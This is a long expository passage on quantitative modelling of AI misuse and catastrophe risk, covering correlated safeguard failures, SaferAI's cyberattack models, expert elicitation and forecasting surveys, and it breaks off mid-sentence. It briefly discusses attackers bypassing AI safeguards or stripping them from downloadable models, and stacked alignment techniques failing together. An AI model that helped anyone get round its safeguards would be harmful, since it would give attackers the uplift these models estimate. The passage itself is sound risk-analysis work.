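Simulations can include one disaster triggering another. Mignan, Wiemer and Giardini (2014), in *The quantification of low-probability–high-consequences events*, simulated 100,000 periods in which disasters struck independently. They then repeated the simulations with a table of conditional probabilities, so that each event could make later ones more or less likely. Losses clustered, and the largest losses grew. The disasters and probabilities were invented, so the experiment demonstrates the method but does not measure the effect for any real place.

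AI developers also stack safeguards, hoping that one will work if another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 would all fail 1 time in 10 billion if their failures were independent, but 1 time in 10 if they always failed together. They examine seven safety techniques and seven possible causes of failure, and tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these causes. For example, a sudden jump in AI capability could defeat several techniques at once. Their analysis is theoretical and does not estimate how often these causes would occur.

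A less reliable safeguard can be the better addition if it fails for different reasons. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. A second one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. An independent safeguard that fails 20% of the time leaves only 2%.

### Long chains and overlapping pathways

An analyst can make a risk look too small by listing many steps. Suppose an attack has eight independent steps, each with a 0.8 probability of success, so the whole attack has a 17% chance of succeeding. An analyst who cautiously gives each step 0.6 gets 1.7%, which is ten times too low, though none of the eight estimates looks unreasonable. Splitting the steps further lowers the estimate again if each new piece gets a probability well below 1. Some steps may also be unnecessary, since an attacker who fails at one may find a way around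 it.

Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, have a similar problem. Touzet and colleagues note that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim. If an argument needs 20 independent claims and each is 99% certain, the chance that all are true is only 82%. They add that risk models built from many factors have the same problem.

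Adding alternative pathways has the opposite effect. Suppose an attacker has four routes, each with a 0.3 probability of success, and needs only one to work. Adding the probabilities gives 1.2, which is impossible, because the sum double-counts cases in which more than one route works. If the routes are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76. If they all depend on AI capability as in the four-step example, it falls to 0.58, because the routes tend to fail together when capability is low. Assuming independence therefore understates this risk when the attacker needs every step and overstates it when any one route is enough.

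Repeated attempts may not be independent either, so an analyst needs to know why they fail as well as how often. A hundred independent attempts with a 1% chance each give a 63% chance of at least one success. But if 1 target in 100 is weak and the rest are secure, a hundred attempts on one randomly chosen target still have only a 1% chance of success. Attackers can also learn from failure, which raises their chance of succeeding later. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which attackers use their first hundred failures to design the next attempt, so a model that treats all attempts alike would underestimate the eventual risk.

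Wisakanto and colleagues try to avoid underestimating risk by keeping the highest well-justified estimates when assessors disagree. They summarize each group of scenarios by its highest risk level, which avoids counting overlapping scenarios twice but can hide an accumulation of smaller risks. For example, if ten independent scenarios each have a 1% probability, the chance that at least one happens is nearly 10%.

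When analysts don't know how events depend on each other, they can still calculate limits on the combined probabilities. If four events each have a probability of 0.3, the probability that all four happen is between 0 and 0.3, and the probability that at least one happens is between 0.3 and 1. Finding the common cause and estimating its probability helps narrow these ranges. In the four-step attack, doubling the probability of high capability from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the risk from 13% to 26%, while doubling the chance of success at every step in the low-capability case, from 0.15 to 0.3, raises the risk only from 13% to 14%.

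## How models of AI misuse are built

In December 2025 SaferAI published nine models of cyberattacks that treat AI capability as a common cause. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated the yearly damage from each kind of attack in three cases. In the first, attackers make little or no use of AI. In the second, they have the best AI of late 2025. In the third, they have a stronger AI that can solve even the hardest tasks the team selected from two benchmarks.

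The method has six steps. The analysts choose scenarios, split each one into factors, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose benchmarks to measure AI capability, ask experts how each factor would change at several levels of capability, and combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

### The risk equation

Each model calculates expected harm from four factors:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

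An attacker may be one person or a whole criminal group. Suppose 100 attackers each make 5 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million (all invented values). This gives the baseline risk, the estimated risk when attackers make little or no use of AI:

100 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million = $10 million a year

Uplift is the increase in attackers' success, number of attempts or damage that is due to AI. If AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, attempts per attacker by 1.2, success by 2 and damage by 1.3, the harm becomes:

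150 × 6 × 0.04 × $1.3 million = $46.8 million a year

No factor has more than doubled, but the total is nearly five times as high. An analyst who considered only the success rate would have forecast $20 million.

To divide the increase among the factors, Murray and colleagues use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The doubling of success accounts for ln 2 ÷ ln 4.68, or 45%, of the increase. The extra attackers account for 26%, the extra damage for 17% and the extra attempts for 12%.

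The misuse models assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities, because they have bypassed its safeguards or modified a model that anyone can download. If safeguards instead had a 50% chance of blocking every attacker from using them, the expected harm in the invented case would be $28.4 million, halfway between the two totals.

### Choosing scenarios and splitting them

SaferAI defines a scenario by its attacker, its target and its method of attack. It ranks attackers from hobbyists to the most capable states, using a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. In a companion paper on the method, Murray and colleagues calculate that their categories allow 560 combinations, far too many to model. They favoured kinds of attack that were already common, removed unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates, and kept only those where they expected AI to make a noticeable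 difference.

The team left out attacks whose risk it expected AI not to change. If most of the nine models show higher risk with AI, this is partly because of that selection, and it doesn't mean that AI raises the risk of most kinds of cyberattack.

Two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target. The team included them to see whether AI would help attackers take on larger and better-defended victims.

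Modellers next split the probability of success into steps. Murray and colleagues did this with ATT&CK, a catalogue from the MITRE Corporation that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 broad objectives, such as getting into a network or extending access within it. A model includes an objective only if failing at it would stop the whole attack. Murray and colleagues also considered drawing a tree of every route through one typical company network, but decided against it because no single network could represent a whole class of victims, there would be little data at that level of detail, and experts would have to estimate too many numbers.

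When an attacker can carry out a step in several ways, analysts can split the step further. Besides the AND and OR gates of a fault tree, SaferAI uses a "choice" gate for cases where any one method is enough but the attacker can try only one. If two independent methods work 30% and 20% of the time, an attacker who can try both has a 44% chance of success (the OR gate), while one who must choose has at best a 30% chance.

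Splitting an attack into smaller steps makes it easier to match each step to a benchmark and shows where a defence would help most. But an expert who estimates whether a state hacking unit will get into a network can draw on general experience, including of methods that nobody has listed. Once the analysts list specific methods, any they missed have a probability of zero in the model. Experts may also imagine different attacks when they estimate the separate steps, so the combined numbers may not describe any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop when splitting further would add more error than it removes.

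### Estimating the risk without AI

The baseline has more data behind it than any other part of the model, but it still contains a good deal of guesswork. In one scenario, a criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. To estimate how many such groups exist, the team started with the affiliates of large ransomware operations, the criminals who carry out attacks with an operation's software. It assumed that three operations had 150 affiliates each and five others had 50 each, or 700 in total.

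The team then assumed that about a third of these, rounded to 200, were groups of around ten people, and that 40% of those groups attacked companies of the right size, which left 80. After narrowing the definition further to this exact kind of attack, it settled on a most likely value of 10, with a 5th percentile of 1 and a 95th percentile of 40. The best evidence for the number of affiliates was that one operation, LockBit, had 193 at its height.

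The number of attackers alone therefore introduces a fortyfold range into the baseline estimate of harm without AI. This affects dollar totals more than uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies harm. If that factor is 4.68, it applies equally to a baseline of $10 million or $40 million. The factor is still uncertain, but not all of the uncertainty in the baseline carries over to it.

For the same scenario, the baseline probabilities of five technical steps, from getting into the network to locking the data, are 60%, 50%, 70%, 65% and 80%. Together they give:

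0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.8 ≈ 0.11

If AI added ten percentage points to the chance of success at each step, even a competent attacker's chance of completing all five would double, to about 0.23.

The baseline is supposed to describe a world in which AI can't solve even the easiest benchmark task that the team uses, but most of the data come from the previous two or three years, when AI could already solve some of the tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for instance, solved 12.5% of the tasks in one of the benchmarks in 2024. Some of the attacks in the data may have involved useful AI, which would make the baseline slightly too high and the uplift slightly too low. A bigger problem is that attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet about attacks, so success rates are hard to find. One expert reviewed each baseline. In a separate check, the team deliberately falsified three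 figures, and a reviewer objected to all of them.

### From benchmark scores to levels of capability

Murray and colleagues considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two, Cybench and BountyBench. They wanted tests that AI had not yet saturated and that other researchers respected, with realistic tasks, fixed scoring and a way to rank the tasks by difficulty. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions and measures difficulty by the time the fastest human team needed. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks in four ways and merged the rankings.

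The models describe an AI's capability by the hardest task it can solve, on the assumption that it can also solve all the easier ones. Actual AI systems are less consistent. The best BountyBench result the team knew of came from an OpenAI system that had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. To convert this into a single level, the team added the ranks:

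3 + 5 + 29 + 35 + 41 = 113

It then found how many tasks, counting up from the easiest, would give nearly the same sum:

1 + 2 + 3 + … + 14 = 105

The models therefore assume that the system can solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. The estimated risk would be too high for an attack that required the skills tested by the other 12 tasks, and too low for an attack that needed only the skills tested by the three harder ones.

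The two benchmarks also don't test how well an AI can deceive a person or negotiate a ransom. For steps that depend on these abilities, experts have to guess how persuasive an AI would be from its performance on technical puzzles. This guess was more reliable when most of an AI's skills improved together. Some experts in SaferAI's study pointed out that developers now train models heavily on technical tasks, so a model may become much better at programming without becoming a better negotiator.

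### Human and simulated experts

No dataset links benchmark scores to the number or success of attacks, so SaferAI used expert elicitation for this part of the model. The basic question was what value a factor would take if a given task were the hardest an AI could solve and the attackers had full use of that AI. Experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again.

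Building such a model takes a lot of work. The ransomware model has ten factors and five levels of capability for each, so every expert had to make 50 estimates, twice. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies.

For the other eight scenarios, the team used simulated experts. It gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles, such as a network defender and a malware analyst, and asked it to reason through each estimate. A human expert then looked for implausible answers.

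Both human and simulated experts made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower.

The estimates of probabilities agree partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds 80% of the time, no estimate can be more than 20 percentage points higher. The number of new attackers AI might attract has no such limit. Errors also compound when quantities are multiplied, so if two factors are each 70% too low, their product is 91% too low. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large.

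Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. The average of the human estimates lay above the middle half of the values, so a minority of very high estimates accounted for much of the increase. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve harder tasks than for a weaker one, although by definition the stronger AI could do everything the weaker one could.

The human experts also disagreed about what keeps people out of ransomware. Some argued that the main barrier is trust rather than technical skill, since LockBit had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. If so, better AI would bring in few newcomers. Others thought newcomers could work independently. Sceptics replied that victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if it comes from a well-known group. A benchmark can't settle this dispute because the dispute is about how criminals choose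 partners and how victims respond.

### The Bayesian network

SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network. Arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors, so entering a score selects the estimates that experts gave for that level of capability. The steps of the attack also depend on each other. If B is the benchmark score and sᵢ means that step *i* succeeds, the probability that the whole attack succeeds is:

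P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Each expert therefore estimates the chance that a step succeeds, assuming that the previous step succeeded and that the AI has a certain score.

An exact calculation would condition each step on all the earlier ones. Conditioning on only the previous step gives the same answer if an attacker can reach that step only by completing all the steps before it and the expert takes this into account. In the earlier four-step attack example, conditioning on only the previous step halved the estimate. Using the benchmark score to specify the AI's capability from the start largely avoids that error.

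The model does not account for other common causes. Some companies are poorly defended in every respect, so an attacker who gets in easily will probably find the later steps easy too. The experts must allow for this in their heads.

The network also leaves out some links between the four main factors. If attacks succeed more often, more people will presumably attempt them, but no arrow runs from success to the number of attackers. In the invented case, if the higher success rate attracted another 50 attackers, the yearly harm would rise from $46.8 million to $62.4 million. Experts may allow for this effect when they estimate the number of attackers at a given benchmark score, but the model doesn't require it.

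Each step can only succeed or fail, although a real attacker might steal half the files or get in but set off an alarm. Each factor depends on only one benchmark, even when two would be informative. The team accepted these simplifications to limit the number of estimates. As a result, the network can calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but not how success at one step changes the chance of success at any other.

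### Combining the estimates

The last step carries the experts' uncertainty through the calculation. A computer fits a probability distribution to each expert's best guess and range. Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and calculates the yearly harm.

Using one expert's estimates at a time preserves some of the dependence between them. Suppose one expert expects 50 attackers and a 1% success rate, while another expects 150 attackers and a 3% success rate. With one attempt per attacker, the first expects 0.5 successful attacks and the second expects 4.5, an average of 2.5. Averaging each factor separately would instead give 100 attackers and a 2% success rate, or 2 successful attacks. This result is lower because separate averaging loses the information that the same expert gave both high estimates.

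Each run of SaferAI's models gives a possible estimate of the harm in an average year, whereas each run for the flooded town simulated one imaginary year. A wide spread in SaferAI's results therefore means that experts are unsure or disagree, and is little help in estimating how bad the worst year in a century might be.

### Results for the nine scenarios

With the AI of late 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios:

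| Attacker's level (1–5) | Attack | Risk compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice fraud through deceptive emails | higher (largest increase) |
| 2 | Data theft and extortion | higher |
| 2 | Theft and sale of login details | higher |
| 3 | Overloading a company's online services | higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a small company | higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large company | lower |
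| 4 | Sabotage of a smaller power utility | higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of a larger power utility | higher |
| 5 | Espionage against a weapons maker | lower |

Total risk was higher at benchmark saturation than with late-2025 AI. The simulated experts often explained this by a bottleneck. For the larger power utility, they thought current AI could not help meaningfully with the most sophisticated part of the attack, but an AI able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could. The spread of the estimates also grew with capability in almost every scenario.

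The late-2025 results are already out of date. One of the two systems the team used to define that level was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Claude Mythos Preview far outperformed in AISI's 2026 tests. The figures for saturation are therefore probably a better guide to the AI of 2026, though the experts had never seen an AI that strong when they estimated its effects.

None of the four factors was the main source of uplift across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor in any scenario. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would increase the risk of arrest and require more equipment.

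This last finding may reflect the simulated experts as much as the attackers. The simulated experts gave lower estimates than the human experts for quantities but similar ones for probabilities. If they did the same in the other eight scenarios, the models would give too little weight to the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and too much to the chance of success.

The evidence was mixed on whether AI would help attackers move on to larger victims. In the ransomware models, more groups attacked small companies, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. In the models of power utilities, the number of attackers grew faster for the larger target, but the number of successful attacks grew faster for the smaller one.

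The largest uplift was for email fraud by amateurs. This is plausible, since AI can write personalised messages and gather information about their recipients. But this attack also depends heavily on persuasion, which neither benchmark measures, so the size of the increase is especially doubtful.

### Why two estimates fell

In the scenarios of espionage and of ransomware against large companies, the estimated harm is lower when attackers have access to AI. This seems odd, but Murray and colleagues give two explanations.

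The first is that the simulated experts thought the tools of late 2025 might slow down or mislead highly skilled attackers. The espionage model multiplies four factors, and all of them fell slightly. If each factor falls by 5%, the total falls by 19%. AI could hinder attackers for a while, but a skilled group that found it unhelpful could stop using it, so it's hard to see why the harm would stay below the baseline for long.

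The second explanation is a statistical side effect. For quantities, SaferAI uses a distribution with this average:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline for the number of attackers has a most likely value of 10 and limits of 1 and 40. The average is 13.5, because the range extends much further above 10 than below it. Suppose a simulated expert then predicts that AI would make no difference and again gives 10 as the most likely value, but with limits of 5 and 15. The average falls to 10, so the model's estimate of the number of attackers falls by 26%, even though the expert predicted no change. If the same thing happened to all four factors, the estimated risk would fall by about 70%.

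The simulated experts often gave ranges that were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline range, even though the team had shown it to them. The same effect lowered individual factors in several other scenarios, including data theft and attacks on online services, but increases in other factors outweighed it. Some of the seven increases may therefore be too small.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They describe the results as illustrations rather than forecasts, and mention that the models leave out improved defences, wholly new kinds of attack and much of the tail. They do think the results can help rank risks and show the direction of change. That is reasonable for comparisons within one scenario, where many of the errors affect both sides of the comparison equally. Comparisons between scenarios are riskier, because the side effect is strongest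 where the baseline range is most skewed, and that skew is unrelated to how useful AI is to the attacker.

### A network for phishing

In January 2026, Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a different design. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* sketches a Bayesian network for phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain information or access. Some nodes describe the attack, such as how well the AI writes, and others describe the defence, such as the company's email filter. The network's output is the probability that an employee opens a malicious email.

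SaferAI's models concentrate on the attacker and continue to the damage in dollars. The Berkeley network stops much earlier but includes the defender explicitly, which can change the answer. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on a link in messages that AI had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The same researchers found that an AI model could detect 97.25% of phishing messages without any false alarms. If a company screened all its email this way, and the messages that got through were no more persuasive than the rest, the chance of a click would be:

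0.54 × 0.0275 ≈ 0.015

On those assumptions, a company that had no filter before would be safer after both sides adopted AI, because the chance of a click would fall from 12% to 1.5%. But the assumptions favor the defender, since attackers can test their messages against the same kind of detector, and the messages that get past it may well be the most convincing ones.

The Berkeley design is meant to show when an AI system is approaching a level of risk that society would find intolerable. Analysts could update the network as new evidence arrived, or work backwards from a bad outcome to its likely causes. Jackson and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks suit this task better than Monte Carlo simulation, which they say usually needs historical data. But the two methods are compatible. SaferAI's models use a network to specify which factors depend on which, and simulation to carry the experts'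 uncertainty through it.

The Berkeley network illustrates a model's structure and does not estimate the overall risk. Jackson and colleagues found plenty of relevant evidence in reports from industry, government and universities, but no standard method for turning test results into probabilities. SaferAI used expert judgement in place of such a method.

### Estimates for biological attack

A third design is to start from a hypothetical test result and work out what it would imply about the risk. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues describe two reports of this type from 2025, one by Luca Righetti on bioterrorism and one by John Halstead and Righetti on computer worms, programs that spread by themselves. One hypothetical result is that, with AI, the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza rises by ten percentage points. The next step is to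 estimate how much this would increase the probability of an event such as an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist.

This starting point is closer to the harm than a benchmark score is, because it concerns what people can do with an AI rather than what the AI can do alone. The relative effect still depends on the baseline. An increase of ten percentage points makes the capable group eleven times as large if 1% of the students could have succeeded without AI, but only a third larger if 30% could have. The few people who would want to carry out such an attack may also differ from students in skill, patience and access to equipment.

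SaferAI could at least begin with reports of real ransomware attacks. For biological attacks, Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent cases sets an upper limit on the baseline, but the limit is loose. Suppose no attack of a certain kind had occurred in 50 years of unchanged conditions. A yearly probability of 6% would be hard to believe, because the chance of 50 years without an attack would then be less than 5%. With a yearly probability of 1%, that chance would be 61%, and with 0.01% it would be close to 100%. The record is consistent with both of these lower values, although one is a hundred times the other, so estimates of the baseline have to rely mainly on judgement about who might attempt such an attack and what stops them.

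## Expert and machine judgement as input and as rival

The first premise of simulation is that analysts know the parts of an event. SaferAI's analysts know that a ransomware group must get into a network before it can lock the data, but they had to ask experts how AI would change the number of such groups and their chance of success.

The resulting model has a mechanistic structure. The order of its steps reflects how attacks work, and total harm is the number of successful attacks times the average damage. But the model doesn't calculate how AI changes each factor, which is the relation that matters most. The ransomware model uses an expert's estimate of how a more capable AI would affect the attackers' success rate, whereas a weather model uses equations to calculate how a warmer sea affects a storm. The first premise therefore holds fairly well for the steps but only weakly for the numbers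 attached to them.

A model whose inputs are opinions is also less likely to reveal anything new. The simulated British winters included wet months with pressure patterns that no one had thought to list, whereas SaferAI's models can produce unexpected results only through the way their numbers combine.

Still, an opinion about one part is easier to replace than an opinion about the total. If a police investigation shows how many ransomware groups are active, analysts can enter that number and keep the rest of the model. Where no direct data exist, *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* proposes borrowing a distribution from a comparable process until enough data on AI are available. For example, analysts might use the uptake of an earlier tool that made hacking easier to estimate how many newcomers AI will attract. Somebody still has to judge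 which processes are comparable, but others can at least check the data.

### What splitting a question gains and loses

Whether splitting makes an estimate more accurate depends on how the errors in the parts are related. Suppose harm is the product of four factors, and an expert's estimate of each is typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The typical error in the total is then a factor of:

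2^√4 = 4

But the expert may overrate AI in general and make every estimate twice as high as it should be. The total is then too high by a factor of:

2⁴ = 16

If the same expert's direct guess at the total would typically be wrong by a factor of 10, splitting helps in the first case and hurts in the second. Errors in the same direction are plausible, since SaferAI's simulated experts gave lower estimates than the human experts for quantities such as the number of attackers.

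Analysts can reduce shared errors by asking different people about different factors, such as a detective about the number of gangs and a network engineer about the success rate. But then none of them has thought about the attack as a whole, and the model can no longer capture how one person's answers about different factors are linked.

Splitting a forecast into steps also shows why people give the answers they do. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 2% chance that anyone will try a certain attack and a 50% chance that it would work, while another thinks an attempt is 50% likely and would have a 2% chance of success. Both put the total risk at 1%, so they would seem to agree if they were asked only for the total. But if the police learned that someone was about to attempt the attack, the first expert's estimate would rise to 50% and the second's only to 2%.

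### Asking for the total

The rival method is to ask for the probability of the final outcome directly. Supporters argue that researchers can measure forecasting skill, so it makes sense to consult forecasters with good records, such as superforecasters, who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a 2026 blog post, describes their usual winning strategy as taking a base rate from historical data and adjusting it slightly for whatever is unusual about the present. A forecaster who estimates the total probability can also allow for pathways that nobody has listed.

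Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems' scores on the institute's own benchmark were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The highest-ranked system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. Direct judgement can therefore also involve splitting a question into parts, but in a simulation the parts and the arithmetic that joins them are written down, so a critic can change one number and see how the total changes.

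### Biological risk with and without AI

The Forecasting Research Institute combined the two approaches in 2025 for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The participants answered again for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular level of capability by early 2026, and for scenarios with safeguards. The table gives the median expert's answers.

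| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar. Participants still had to judge most of the pathway as a whole, including who would attempt an attack and whether it would spread, but the conditions separated out AI capability, which researchers can test.

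The participants were badly wrong about that part. Most expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but when the institute ran the test with the biosecurity group SecureBio, it found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. An expert who gave exactly the median answers can't have put the chance of AI reaching that level in time above 20%, because 0.2 × 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%.

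The conditional question made this mistake easy to correct. Once the test result was known, the experts' answers implied a risk of around 1.5% rather than 0.3%. Anyone who had asked only for the total risk would have learned that the experts had underestimated AI, but not how much that changed the risk. The rest of their judgement, about what people would do with the ability, has had no comparable test.

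However, the fivefold increase can't be attributed to uplift alone. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* uses an election to illustrate the problem. Forecasters might expect a weak economy if the opposition wins, only because a weak economy would help the opposition win. Similarly, an AI that matches virologists on one test will probably be good at many other things, so part of the increase may reflect those other abilities.

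The experts estimated that the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But one of the institute's conditions was that leading AI models remain proprietary, so the estimate is of little use for judging a world in which anyone can download a similarly capable model and remove its safeguards.

### Forecasts of a global catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of monthly surveys meant to record what experts and the public believe about AI, and why (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In May and June 2026, the institute asked the panel about catastrophes that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of such a catastrophe from AI in a slow-progress scenario, where AI remains a capable assistant,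 and a rapid-progress one, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard on which AI models answer similar questions. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares AIRO's first results with the experts' unconditional forecasts.

| Probability of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
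|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no condition | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO, no condition | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

In the panel's forecasts, rapid progress makes a catastrophe more than 12 times as likely by 2030 and about five times as likely by 2050 and 2100. The institute's general figure of about five therefore understates the effect for 2030. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves less time for laws and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity.

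The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses four of the highest-scoring AI models on a general capabilities index. Each model searches the web, chooses its own sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. The models repeat the exercise every week, and a dashboard shows their median forecast. The institute presents AIRO as a supplement to human judgement. Its main attraction is that AI models can answer hundreds of questions without fatigue and update their answers as soon as the news changes.

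The four models are less independent than four separate experts would be. At launch, two came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all could read the same websites, including the institute's report of what its experts had said. Agreement between AIRO and the experts is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

The models' forecasts for 2050 also ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Since AIRO replaces its models as better ones appear, a change in the headline number may come from a new model rather than a change in the risk.

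AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on AI capability. When each model assumed that the best score on the capabilities index in six months would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of the risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. This usefully connects capability with harm, but the dashboard doesn't calculate the connection from a model of how the harm would occur.

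### Two expert surveys that seem to conflict

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher estimates of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 than LEAP does. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Its 272 experts went through three rounds between September and November 2025. They gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures. They gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance, which is 70 times the 0.3% that LEAP's experts gave for an AI-related catastrophe of any kind.

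Most of the gap comes from the two surveys' different definitions of a catastrophe. In LEAP, a catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity, or over 800 million people. In the Delphi study, a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses is enough. Various harms without a death toll also count, such as a total surveillance state or a power failure across several countries.

LEAP's survey contains a question that helps bridge the two definitions. It asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62% and, if one does happen, the chance that it comes by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate for 2031:

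0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 0.16

The same panel's estimate is about 50 times as high with the lower threshold and one more year. This overstates the effect of the Delphi definition because 50 deaths is a far lower bar than a million, although both surveys use the same figure of $100 billion.

The surveys also differed in what they assumed governments and companies would do. The Delphi figure of 21% is based on the assumption that they add no new protections against AI risks. When Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to assume practical and cost-effective measures, the figure for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%. LEAP's experts could expect some such measures when they answered the question about the smaller event, and their 16% lies between the two Delphi figures. The two panels may still disagree about AI weapons, because the events aren't the same, but the difference is much smaller than the gap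 between the headline numbers.

The wording of the Delphi questions probably also raised the study's estimates. LEAP asked about a single event, while Saeri and colleagues asked how much harm each kind of risk would cause over five years. They first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more than that every year. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, for instance, reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, and five such years would total more than $100 billion without any single disaster. AI is responsible for only part of those losses, but an expert who added up several years of AI-enabled crime could reasonably call the total catastrophic on the study's scale.

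Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea might put 20 points on each, and many people would hesitate to give any level zero. This may be why, even with protective measures, the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including the risk that AI works less well for some groups of people than for others.

Saeri and colleagues also reported averages, while LEAP reported medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 90%, the average is almost 10% but the median is 1%. The average and median could be far apart here, because the Delphi experts disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

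The panels also differed. The Delphi study recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom volunteered, and asked them to rate only the risks they knew well. Only 84 of the 272 listed weapons and cyberattacks among their areas of expertise. LEAP's experts are a broader group. Its *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier round, surveyed 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes. People who choose to study a danger probably worry about it more than their colleagues do, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised their estimates. Neither survey can show how much of that extra worry comes from knowledge and how much from selection.

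The 18 Delphi figures also can't be combined into a probability that at least one catastrophe will happen. If each risk had a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they always occurred together, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues expect the outcomes to be correlated, and they didn't ask for this probability.

### What a good forecasting record shows

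The best evidence for direct judgement comes from contests on questions with known answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which chance could easily explain, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot. Combining more bots did not help, and a team of all 274 scored about 12 points worse than the professionals.

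This is an impressive result, and it gives good reason to use AI for ordinary forecasts. It is much weaker evidence about a catastrophe with a probability of 0.3%, partly because of the way such contests keep score. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For an ordinary event that happens, forecasts of 60% and 80% score:

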